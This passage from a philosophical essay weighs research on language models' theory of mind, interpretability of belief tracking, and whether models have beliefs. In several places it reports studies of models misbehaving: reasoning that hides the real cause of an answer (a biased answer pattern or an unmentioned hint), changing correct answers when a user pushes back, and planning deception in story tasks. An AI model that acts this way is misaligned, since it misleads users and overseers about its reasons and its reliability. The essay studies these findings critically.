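They also reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues had collected on a reworded set of questions about where characters will look or think things are. These scores, in percentages, show why it is risky to report false-belief results alone:

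| Model | Character is mistaken | Character knows the facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no trained reasoning) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

A program that always named the place where the character left the object would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored more like this program than like one that understood who knew what, so o1-preview's high score in the first column doesn't show that it had mastered false belief. DeepSeek R1's scores were more balanced, with about the same average as o1-preview's.

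### New stories and newer models

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates new stories to rule out familiar ones. Characters move between rooms without always seeing each other move, and the model has to say where one character thinks another is. In very short stories, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the standard false-belief plot but only 75% and 87%, respectively, on random plots of the same length. Twelve students with no training for the task averaged 96% on the program's stories.

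The latest version of the study includes GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models, all from 2026. The models answered two kinds of question about stories with 100 events. One kind was about beliefs, such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The other kind had the same answer but was about facts, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Every model did worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4, though much newer, scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4 on them.

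This comparison doesn't quite isolate understanding of belief, because the factual question specifies which moment in the story to look for, whereas the model has to work that out for the belief question. Some of the older models' errors were also not mistakes about minds. GPT-4 often responded that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering.

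All the models scored lowest on a separate set of questions about characters' goals. This is some evidence against the view that beliefs are hard to learn to understand and desires take no extra learning. But stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.4, and scores on these tests have risen quickly before, so the gap may not last.

### From belief to reasons, and from reasons to conduct

Yuling Gu and colleagues came closest to Hutto's distinction in 2024 with SimpleToM, a set of stories. In one story, Mary picks up a tin of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. A model first had to say whether Mary knew about the mould, then whether she would pay for the crisps or report them, and finally whether paying was reasonable.

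Most models correctly answered that Mary didn't know. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay, and worse still at judging her behaviour reasonable. They could apparently grasp a belief but not use it to make sense of an action, which is the gap Hutto describes.

The gap was also easy to narrow. When the researchers reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what Mary knew, its success at predicting what she would do rose from about half to a little over 80%. So the model could connect the belief with the action, but often didn't without a reminder. An adult who says "But she doesn't know it's mouldy, does she?" gives a child much the same help.

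Asking why can help too. In one of de Haan and colleagues' examples, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes". Without its reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. This resembles story time as Hutto describes it, except that Claude began its reply with "You're right to question this!". It may have treated the question as a hint that it was wrong, as children do when an adult asks them something twice.

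None of these tests required a model to explain a person's action by naming a belief and a desire that fit together, and then to revise the explanation after learning something new about the person. The experiment proposed earlier for children would test this directly and be cheap to run with models.

Evidence about conduct is more recent. Keller and Eisenmann describe work from 2024 in which Thilo Hagendorff found that GPT-4 could choose a deceptive strategy, for instance when a burglar asks where something valuable is. GPT-4 was still answering a question about a story, however. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others. Its statistics imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people in about 55%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 34%. Two small, older Claude models almost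 never succeeded.

GPT-5 can therefore do better than people at a task that depends on what somebody else will believe. Toddlers also act on what someone else believes when they hand a mistaken adult the object she wants, years before they can answer questions about her belief. Language models seem to have learned to answer such questions about stories before they could act on what others believe. If so, the order in which children acquire these abilities reflects how children live rather than the abilities themselves.

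### How much text would a child need?

Base models start training with random weights and no principles about minds, but some of them became sensitive to what characters had seen. This is evidence against Fodor and Carruthers's suggestion that nobody could learn such things from what they hear and read. It also partly answers Ratcliffe's doubt about whether the relevant structures appear in narratives at all, since text as a whole contains information about how beliefs affect actions.

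Models trained on text alone have had only modest success. The best base models in the 41-model study got about three-quarters of the passages right, where chance would be half. The models that do much better have also been trained using human ratings of their answers or automated checks of their reasoning, and many have learned from images. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this extra training with the way other people reward children for communicating cooperatively. If they are right, correction helps models as well as children. Among the 41 open-weight models, however, those with instruction training did not do significantly better than those without it, after controlling for size and the amount of training text. Correction may help mainly by teaching a model to use what it has already learned.

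The amount of text is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about children. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words. That is roughly what a child has encountered by early adolescence, and a four-year-old who passes a false-belief test has heard far less. The Pythia models were trained on well over a thousand times that limit and learned nothing useful about false belief. The best OLMo 2 model was trained on tens of thousands of times the limit.

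Something else must make up the difference for children. Trott and colleagues mention experience of the physical world, social interaction and innate constraints as possibilities. Hutto would choose social interaction and Fodor an innate theory, and the models' results fit both explanations. The results count against a version of Hutto's conjecture, which he never held, in which nursery stories and a pattern detector are enough. His comparison with connectionist networks makes that version look more plausible than it is.

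None of these studies controlled what their models learned from, so they can't show whether stories matter. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on different texts. One model would get stories about people who act for reasons, a second would get the same stories without words such as "think" and "want", and a third would get unconnected sentences containing those words. Peskin and Astington's result with picture books suggests that the second model might do as well as the first.

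With only as much text as a child gets, all three would probably fail. A fairer test of Hutto's hypothesis would start with a model that can already handle simple remarks about what people want and think, then train it on the stories. If the stories improved its explanations of new characters' actions more than the unconnected sentences did, that would be evidence that the pattern is in the stories and that a simple learner can find it there.

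### A learner that starts with nothing

The training records of OLMo 2 are some evidence against the circularity objection, which holds that nobody can learn about reasons from stories because following a story already requires an understanding of reasons. The model first mastered grammar, then learned to keep track of where things were, and only later became somewhat sensitive to what characters had seen. At each stage it learned from texts that it could not yet fully handle. Hutto needs learning from stories to work this way, and the model had no prior grasp of belief.

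A critic can reply that the model never follows a story, because it only predicts words. If following a story means predicting and explaining what the characters do, then models have learned to do much of this. If it means having thoughts about David and his wine, test scores can't settle whether a model has any. But then a child's correct answers about Maxi don't settle whether she has such thoughts either, and psychologists have to rely on everything else they know about her.

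Language models pose a bigger problem for Strickland and Jacob's broader argument that people learn from speakers only by recognising what the speakers intend. A model begins its main training unable to recognise anything, yet it extracts an enormous amount from what people have written. Even someone who denies that models understand language has to admit that this much information is available to a learner who begins without mindreading.

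Jacob could make a more modest claim. A child doesn't hear trillions of words, so she needs a faster way to learn, and she may find it in recognising what people mean. This seems right, and it would explain why she needs so much less text than a model. But to recognise what her father means, she may only need to follow his finger to the wolf, and on Gallagher and Hutto's account that takes no concept of belief.

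## What happens inside a model when it tracks beliefs and gives reasons?

A model that predicts David will go to the garage may have kept track of what he saw, or it may have learned that people in stories look for things where they left them. Psychologists trying to tell which of these a child is doing can ask her more questions. Researchers with an open-weight model can also record every number the model computes while producing its answer, and change some of them.

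### Reading activations and changing them

A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. The activations for the last word before the answer determine which word the model predicts.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to guess something from a model's activations. They might run the model on 1,000 stories, with David away in half of them, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations carry information about whether David was away. But this shows only that the activations covary with David's absence, as a tree's rings covary with its age. The model might never use the information.

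The second method tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two stories and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the model's answer changes from "garage" to "fridge", those activations help produce the answer. A similar experiment on rats could show whether they use the sequences in their place cells to choose a route.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show how far the results of the two methods can differ. They gave models text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. A probe on the activations at the colour words could tell perfectly which colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief. But when the researchers changed the part of those activations that controls the answer, this affected answers to questions about Anna and about the real cup almost equally. That part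 therefore did not keep the two colours apart, although the activations contained the information needed to distinguish them.

Changing a model's activations can also mislead researchers, because it may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. They therefore compare their changes with random ones, or remove part of the model during an ordinary run to see whether it works without that part.

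### Looking back at the story

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) copied activations between pairs of simple stories to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, answers questions about them. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" if asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" if asked what Bob believes is in it.

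The model doesn't carry the word "coffee" forward from the story in case somebody asks. It uses something like cloakroom tickets, where one half stays on the coat and the guest keeps the other. The tickets are marks for the order in which things appeared:

| Layers | What happens when the question is about Carla and the cup |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Carla" and "cup" each carry a mark for being second of their kind |
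| 33–38 | "Coffee" carries copies of both marks, along with its own mark as the second drink |
| By 34 | The question brings copies of the marks for Carla and the cup to the last position |
| 34–52 | The model has matched the copies, and the last position carries the mark for the second drink |
| 52–56 | The model uses this mark to find "coffee" and fetch the word |

Prakash and colleagues call each matching step a "lookback". Their best evidence comes from a swap using a second story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so that the right answer was the first drink. The model answered "tea" in all 80 cases when they copied the activations at the last position after layer 56, but "beer" when they copied them from a layer between 34 and 52.

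Beer was the wrong answer in both stories, but the lookback account predicts it, because at those layers the copied activations carry the mark for the first drink, which was beer in the original story. It is hard to see why a model that was already carrying the word "tea" would answer "beer".

Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say that he believes the cup contains coffee. Copying the activations for that sentence into a story where Bob can't see her changes the answer only when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations for the question and answer changes it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers have to copy both, which makes sense if the lookback needs matching information from both places. They think this lookback fetches the mark for the person Bob watched, but they can't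 confirm it using stories with only two characters.

Prakash and colleagues selected stories that the model answered correctly, so their account describes the model's successes and may not explain its failures. In the main stories, a character who misses an event is ignorant rather than mistaken, so these stories are a weaker test than the one about Maxi and his chocolate. However, they report finding the mechanism with a second, independent set of stories.

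### A shared slot and two switches

Prakash's questions are all about what somebody believes, so they can't show how a model distinguishes beliefs from facts. Steele and colleagues asked smaller models from three families about both.

They found that a small part of the activations, which they call a slot, holds the colour without marking it as believed or real. At the end of the question, another part, the router, selects whether the model reads out the believed or the real colour. To test this, they inserted router activations from a text about a different object in a different colour into the question about the cup. The model never answered with the other object's colour, as it would have if the router carried a colour. It gave the cup's believed colour when the activations came from a text about belief, and the real colour when they came from a text about reality.

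Belief and reality each have their own router. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router from an ordinary run cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%. Removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Steele and colleagues accept that a lookback supplies the colour when a model has to work out what Anna believes from what she saw, but add that the colour reaches the same slot without that lookback when the text states her belief. Changing who Anna could see flipped the answer in about 99% of cases where the model had to work out her belief, and hardly ever where the text stated it. They also suspect that their router may be close to one half of Prakash's ticket, but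 they haven't tested this.

The researchers in both studies varied the order, so the results show more than a habit of naming the place or colour that came last. However, neither study includes a desire. They explain how a model identifies what Anna believes about the cup, but not how it would combine that belief with what she wants, which is the step Hutto thinks stories teach.

### Heads that form during training

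Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, looked for the parts of a model that handle belief and followed them through training. They gave models a text saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and asked either where James thinks it is or where it really is. The text doesn't include the second answer, New Jersey, so a model needs to have learned it in training.

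In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, switching off one attention head in the fifth layer cut correct answers about James's belief from 86% to 34%. The model still got 71% of the factual questions right. Switching off three heads in later layers cut correct factual answers from 78% to 21%, but raised correct answers about James's belief to 100%. Neither change much harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

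The model could report James's belief within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. It learned more slowly to give the fact instead of his belief. As each ability grew, switching off the attention heads that supported it did more damage.

Wang and colleagues' term "belief heads" may overstate what the early head does. A model can say where James thinks the final is by repeating the only place the text mentions, without understanding that he could be wrong. This would explain why Pythia can pass this test although it stayed at chance on the passages about David and his wine. It would also explain why answers about James became perfect when the later heads, which favour the fact, were turned off. In larger models, more heads were involved in keeping answers to the facts.

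The way the study was done also gives some reason for caution. An AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 formed the hypotheses and ran the experiments, and some of the paper's references are wrong. For example, the reference for a statistical method leads to Wellman's meta-analysis of false-belief tasks. The comparisons with random heads are reassuring, but somebody else should repeat the work.

### Agents matter more than events

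Hutto requires only that a story describe two events in order, although the stories that interest him are about people who act for reasons. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of which of these, the order of events or the people, matters more in how a language model processes stories. They used another kind of network to break activations down into thousands of "features" and picked out those that were more active the more a text read like a story. They sorted these features by whether they were most closely associated with agency (people who experience and respond to events), the sequence of events, or the setting.

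They then removed each group and had the model write stories, which other language models scored from 1 to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores fell as follows:

| Features removed | Agency | Sequence of events | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| Events (414) | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.91 |
| Setting (381) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

In Llama, removing the agency features damaged the sequence of events more than removing the event features did. The two groups were about equal in size, so size can't be the reason. The same happened in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, but there the agency group was nearly twice as large.

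When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features wrote repair instructions. Without its event features, it wrote a story in which nothing happens, about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to ride his bike and go to the park.

This loosely fits Hutto's picture. Models trained only to predict text learned to organise stories largely around the people in them, so that organisation must be fairly easy to find in text. But "agency" here covers emotions and relationships as well as reasons. Many of the features also seem to respond to punctuation, and Liu and colleagues call their interpretation tentative. They did find that removing the story features made both models worse at choosing the right ending for a short story, with no comparable loss on science questions, but they did not ask the models why a character had acted.

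### When models explain their own answers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed a rough sum of about 92. Another computed that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

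Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations of their sums, and learned to add by predicting the results. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. A sceptic about Hutto could say that a model that learns to give reasons from text learns only what people say about their conduct, regardless of what produces its own.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the question was about a method rather than reasons. A woman who says at once that 6 and 9 make 15 can't say how her brain worked it out either, and people don't usually take that to mean she doesn't know her reasons.

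Other experiments examine the reasons models give for their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for reasoning models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

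These explanations are wrong about why the models answered as they did, and folk psychology uses reasons to explain why people act. If a woman says she left because of an insult, she implies that she would otherwise have stayed. The models gave their arguments as the reason for their answer, but they would have answered differently without the hint.

### Can models learn to report themselves better?

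Newer results are more encouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that training can make models describe their own aims and tendencies more faithfully. It also warns that these descriptions can depend heavily on how somebody asks, and that training models to be honest about their internal processing can make them generally less capable.

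*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model whose self-reports became more accurate even though the researchers trained it only to make a certain kind of decision. At an early checkpoint, it already decided quite well, but the correlation between its decisions and what it said about them was only 0.25. With further training, the correlation rose to 0.83, while the decisions improved only slightly.

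A match like this is not enough for introspection. A shopper who says that she chose a jam for its price may be right only because most people choose jam that way. The researchers therefore also require that a report be grounded in whatever produces the behaviour. Inside the model, they found several signs that its reports and its decisions depended on the same localised cause. If so, the model's self-description drew on that cause and not just on plausible stories from human text.

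*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests the same idea with models trained to predict how they would behave if something in a question were different. The models' behaviour drifted during this training, while the explanations they were learning from stayed fixed. By the end, the models described their changed behaviour better than those explanations did. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would have kept describing its old behaviour.

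Researchers still disagree about how to measure any of this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. One reason is that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a mismatch between what it says and what it does next may be partly due to chance. This objection is weaker against Turpin's results, because the wrong answers there leaned systematically towards (A).

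### People get their reasons wrong too

Nisbett and Wilson made a larger argument that included the shoppers who didn't know a stocking's position had affected their choice. In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this roughly doubled the chance that a student would give the associated answer, in this case the brand Tide. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and instead said that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

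Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by drawing on shared ideas about why people do such things. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. Someone who had learned from stories which reasons sound sensible could easily produce such explanations, and so could a language model.

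In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will defend choices they didn't make. They gave 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. One explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

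People may not invent all their reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a 2021 study of choice blindness that used a brain-computer interface. Participants' reports depended both on signals from their own decision and on what the experimenters told them. False feedback had more influence when the signals were weak, and participants could be very confident in wrong reports.

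In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked Claude whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if he also inserted activations for "bread" at an earlier point, Claude became more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Claude's reply seems to have depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on what sounded reasonable, though the effect was unreliable.

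Hutto advises people to ask others for their reasons instead of guessing, and these studies are mixed evidence for that advice. They concern small effects and choices that hardly matter, where people have little to go on. Asking Jane why she was late is still a good way to find out that she had the wrong room. But the studies do show that the fluency of an explanation, from a person or a model, is poor evidence that it is accurate.

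### Covariation, function and content

A radical enactivist can accept every causal finding about Carla's cup and Anna's belief. Hutto and Myin would object only to the claim that the model's activations have content. If a cloakroom attendant pins the wrong half of a ticket to a coat, a guest goes home in somebody else's coat, but the ticket was never false. Similarly, an activation pattern that goes with the second drink could cause the model to retrieve a word without being true or false.

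But they can't treat these results as mere decoding, because the swaps show that the model itself uses the marks. The remaining question is whether this use gives the marks content.

A teleosemanticist would say that it does, because the marks have a function. Training kept the settings that led to good predictions, and it shaped the layers that write the marks together with the layers that read them. Bees' dancing and their following of dances evolved together in much the same way. On this view, when the researchers' swap makes the model answer "beer", the mark at the last position is false, because it picks out the first drink and the question was about the second.

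But the teleosemanticist has to say what the activations are about, and the frog's problem returns. Suppose that the slot and the router together lead the model to answer "blue" about Anna. Their content could be any of these:

- Anna believes that the cup is blue.
- The text attributes the colour blue to Anna's belief about the cup.
- "Blue" is likely to be the next word.

In ordinary text, all three are usually true together. The last is a strong candidate for a base model, because training rewarded predicting the next word. Later training on people's ratings may favour one of the others. Steele's results rule out the simpler view that the slot alone means that Anna believes something, since the slot works the same way for a question about the real cup.

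Researchers could distinguish some of these candidates by testing a case where they differ. They could tell a model that a printer has replaced every "blue" in a book with "green", then give it a page from the book to complete. If the slot still held blue while the model correctly predicted "green", the slot would not be just a record of the likely next word.

Deciding between the teleosemanticist and the radical enactivist is harder, because they can agree on the whole mechanism. It would help to know how many kinds of response depend on the same state in the model. So far Steele and colleagues have tested only which colour or material the model names. Suppose that a single change to what the model has stored about David's belief changed where it predicted he would go, the reason it gave for his going there, and whether it warned him that the wine had moved. Saying that the model represents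 David's mistaken belief would then explain all three. An enactivist would need a separate account of each response, or some other explanation of why they changed together, as they would for the dog who expects dinner at five.

Hutto and Myin would probably be more impressed if a model corrected itself. Researchers could alter the slot so that the model gives the wrong colour, then run the story through it again without indicating that anything is wrong. If the model withdrew its answer because it conflicted with the story, it would be doing some of what the girl does when she walks up to the fox. Even then, Hutto and Myin might attribute the content to the withdrawn sentence rather than to anything in the model's activations.

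## Do models that give reasons have beliefs, and what follows for eliminativism?

If a user asks a chatbot to play David and say why he went to the garage, it will reply with something like "I wanted the wine, and I thought it was still there." Nobody thinks the chatbot wanted wine. If the user then asks why it recommended a particular corkscrew, it might say that it wanted to help and thought this one would be easy to use. This answer has the same form as David's, and the chatbot could have learned to produce both from the same kind of text.

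So a model that is good at giving reasons may not act for reasons itself. It has to fit David's belief and desire together to explain what he did, but to act for a reason, it would need a belief and a desire of its own, and both would have to affect what it did.

### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that models do have beliefs and desires, and that this is fairly easy to see. Their argument goes roughly like this:

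1. Models understand questions and answer them, as anyone who talks to one can observe.
2. Mental features come in networks. Whoever reliably answers questions normally knows things, and whoever acts normally has intentions and goals.
3. So models know things and have intentions and goals, and they are full cognitive agents.

Philosophers have often imagined systems that behave like people but have no minds. Cappelen and Dever say that such cases don't affect their argument, because they treat a model's answers as evidence that it has a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Similarly, if Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to think he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't weaken the evidence.

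The knife would be much weaker evidence if Jones were standing on a film set. What a chatbot says may likewise be weaker evidence of mental states, because developers train it to produce the sort of thing a person would say. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are excellent at detecting mental states, but people acquired this ability by dealing with one another and with animals, not with systems built to sound human.

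This doubt applies more to some mental states, such as desire, than to others, such as knowledge. When a model keeps naming the right capitals, its success is real, and saying that it knows them explains that success. But a model may say it wants to help only because helpful people say that.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also treats beliefs and desires differently. He distinguishes deep theories, on which a belief is a particular kind of internal state, from shallow ones, on which having a belief is being disposed to respond in the right ways. He adopts a shallow theory partly to give models the benefit of the doubt.

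Frankish asked ChatGPT where Balzac got married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, got married. ChatGPT's replies all fitted a wedding in Berdychiv, Ukraine. He thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. By this test, models have millions of beliefs, although on another trial ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris.

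Frankish follows Daniel Dennett's advice to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A model has no needs, so it has no reason to want to inform or comfort anyone. Frankish credits it with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the "chat game", in which the player tries to give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. He describes models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

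Frankish argues that people, unlike these models, do much more than play the chat game. A woman who says she is thirsty also goes to the tap, and anyone who wants to predict both what she says and what she does should assume that she wants a drink.

This answer is less helpful for distinguishing people from the newest systems. Developers now build agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. A coding agent edits files, runs tests and tries something else if they fail. It seems useful, by Frankish's own standard, to say that the agent wants the tests to pass. He allows for desires that merely serve the desire to play the game, and he could count this as one of them. But if the chat game includes repairing software, we learn much less from saying that a model wants only to play it.

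### Inner states and stable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate two questions: whether models represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident about representation, because they think models satisfy a condition from each of the leading theories:

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information | Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations what was on each square, with an error rate of 1.7% |
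| These states affect behaviour | Changing the activations for a square changed which moves the model predicted |
| The system reasons sensibly with them | GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop much as people do, giving more weight to its structure than to why somebody had made it |
| Their structure matches what they represent | After seeing colour values for shades of red only, GPT-3 could work out values for blues |
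| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction errors |

Radical enactivists can accept nearly everything in the table's right-hand column. They deny that information, structure and function are enough for content, so for them the table is only another example of the Hard Problem. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention later evidence that the Othello model relies on thousands of narrow rules, which makes its reasoning look less like a person's.

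Goldstein and Levinstein are more guarded about action. Coding agents make and follow long plans, but users set their goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of aims. That users set the goals doesn't seem decisive, since employees often pursue goals that someone else has set. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. Slightly rewording a request can change what a model does, but something that wanted a particular result should pursue it however the request was worded.

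They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without changing its mind. The first reply is odd but testable, because each agent should at least be coherent within its own conversation. The second is riskier, because it could excuse almost any inconsistency unless researchers had another way to find out what the model believed.

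Researchers disagree about whether to look for beliefs inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that studying its internal states will gradually settle the question for anyone who holds a deep theory. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think matching internal states to beliefs and desires is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour.

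*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing early models as having beliefs isn't necessarily useful, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. So at least some of the instability belonged to earlier models. The study leaves open whether a model has beliefs just because describing it that way predicts its behaviour well.

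### Playing a part

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three views of models: as mindless machines, as role-players, and as minimal cognitive agents. People who hold the first view often say that a model only predicts the next word. Shevlin answers that one description of a system doesn't rule out another. For example, people can tell whether a room is too warm, even if we can fully explain how their nerve cells respond to heat.

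Role-play explains some of the stranger things models say. In 2025 Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a small shop in its office. At one point, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can reasonably treat this as a line Claude had picked up, rather than a belief that it could wear clothes.

An actor who plays an angry man isn't angry, but he intends to seem angry, and that intention explains his performance. Shevlin asks what would explain a model's performance if there were no actor behind it. For a base model, the answer may be that it stitches together fragments of what many people have written. He finds this explanation less convincing for a system that keeps up one persona while it searches the web, takes in new information and cooperates with other systems.

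Shevlin therefore leans towards regarding models as minimal cognitive agents, and suggests that belief comes in degrees. A state may be more or less responsive to evidence, available for reasoning about other subjects, and emotionally charged. A chess computer's "beliefs" are useful only for chess, whereas a model can combine what it has learned about weddings with what it has learned about Ukraine. This seems a sensible way to describe the differences, but Shevlin sets aside whether any of these states has content in a demanding sense, which radical enactivists would ask about.

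### Patterns, bodies and stakes

Other enactivists deny that models understand anything, and one of their arguments is that we can explain what models do without assuming that they understand. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about Covid. It replied, much as a person might, that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They think such replies are possible because people's language is full of patterns that reflect their experiences and dealings with one another. A model can pick up and rearrange these patterns, and readers fill in whatever is missing.

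This is a good explanation of why a system could learn so much from text, but not of what the system does with what it has learned. The experiments on Carla's cup and Anna's belief suggest that models keep track of who saw what, which they could do while also relying on patterns in language.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that text couldn't capture language in full, because language is something people do together. They think models lack three features of human language use: embodiment, participation, and precariousness, which means that a living thing has to keep acting to avoid falling apart. They regard an exchange with a baby who can't yet talk as a better example of minimal language use than producing grammatical sentences without a body.

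They illustrate the difference with "algospeak", the substitute words people invent to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". People change the language this way because they have something at stake, since their posts could be deleted. A model can learn the new word, but it doesn't have that stake.

Wanting things may well require having something at stake, but it is less clear why belief should. A person who doesn't care about Balzac can still believe that he married in Paris, and be wrong. Birhane and McGann could reply that she learned to have beliefs by talking about things that did matter to her.

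### Models and radical enactivism's own conditions

Hutto and Myin's account suggests two conditions for a model to have beliefs with content. The model's responses would have to be directed at things, as natural selection has directed a frog's snap at flies. The model would also have to take part in a practice in which people judge what they say by whether it matches how things are.

Models did not evolve by natural selection, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces errors. They think this difference doesn't matter because both processes make it possible to distinguish success from failure. That seems right if Hutto and Myin need only a history that makes some responses count as misses. Hutto and Myin already give learning a role in shaping what babies respond to.

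But training might direct a model at the wrong things. In its main phase of training, a model does better by predicting the word "garage" whether or not there is a garage, so if it is directed at anything, it is probably directed at text. Training on people's ratings may direct it at approval. A better candidate for being directed at the world would be an agent whose developers reward it when its program runs, because a running program is part of the world and not just text.

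If Hutto and Myin insist that being directed at things requires natural selection itself, then models aren't directed at anything, so they can't begin to take part in a practice or acquire thoughts with content, however well they talk. Hutto and Myin would then have to explain why training isn't a good enough substitute.

The condition about taking part in a practice is harder to apply. A model's sentences can be true or false in English, but so can the sentences in a book, and a book has no beliefs. A rater marking down a model's mistake is a bit like a mother shaking her head when her daughter calls a cat a dog. Hutto and Myin want more than this, such as the girl's readiness to take back what she said about a different animal when she walks closer and sees for herself that it is a fox.

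A coding agent sometimes does something very similar. It reports that it has fixed a fault, runs a test, finds the program still fails, and withdraws its report. The agent may do this only because training rewarded it, but other people also taught the girl to take back what she gets wrong.

Correcting an agent when it is right would be more revealing. Someone who answers only to other people will accept any firm correction, while someone who answers to the facts will accept good corrections and resist bad ones. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten models classify texts and then challenged them with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time and became less accurate on average, so they seemed to be answering to the user. Those models are now old, and an agent that can check the facts for itself may do better, so researchers should repeat the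 test on current agents with both good and bad corrections.

A model that corrects a mistake in one conversation may repeat it in the next, because its settings normally stay the same while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's view that people believe only what they are able to change their minds about. They reply that a model can change its mind within a conversation. That may be enough, since a person with severe amnesia can also make a claim, check it and take it back, even if she forgets the exchange by the next day.

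So Hutto and Myin have good reason to deny content to a base model that only continues text. But they haven't said enough about natural selection, or about what taking part in a practice requires, to settle whether an agent has content if it checks its own claims and accepts correction from its users.

### Do models show that beliefs are idle in people?

An eliminativist could use language models in the following argument:

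1. Language models give reasons for what people do, and for what they do themselves.
2. They have no beliefs or desires.
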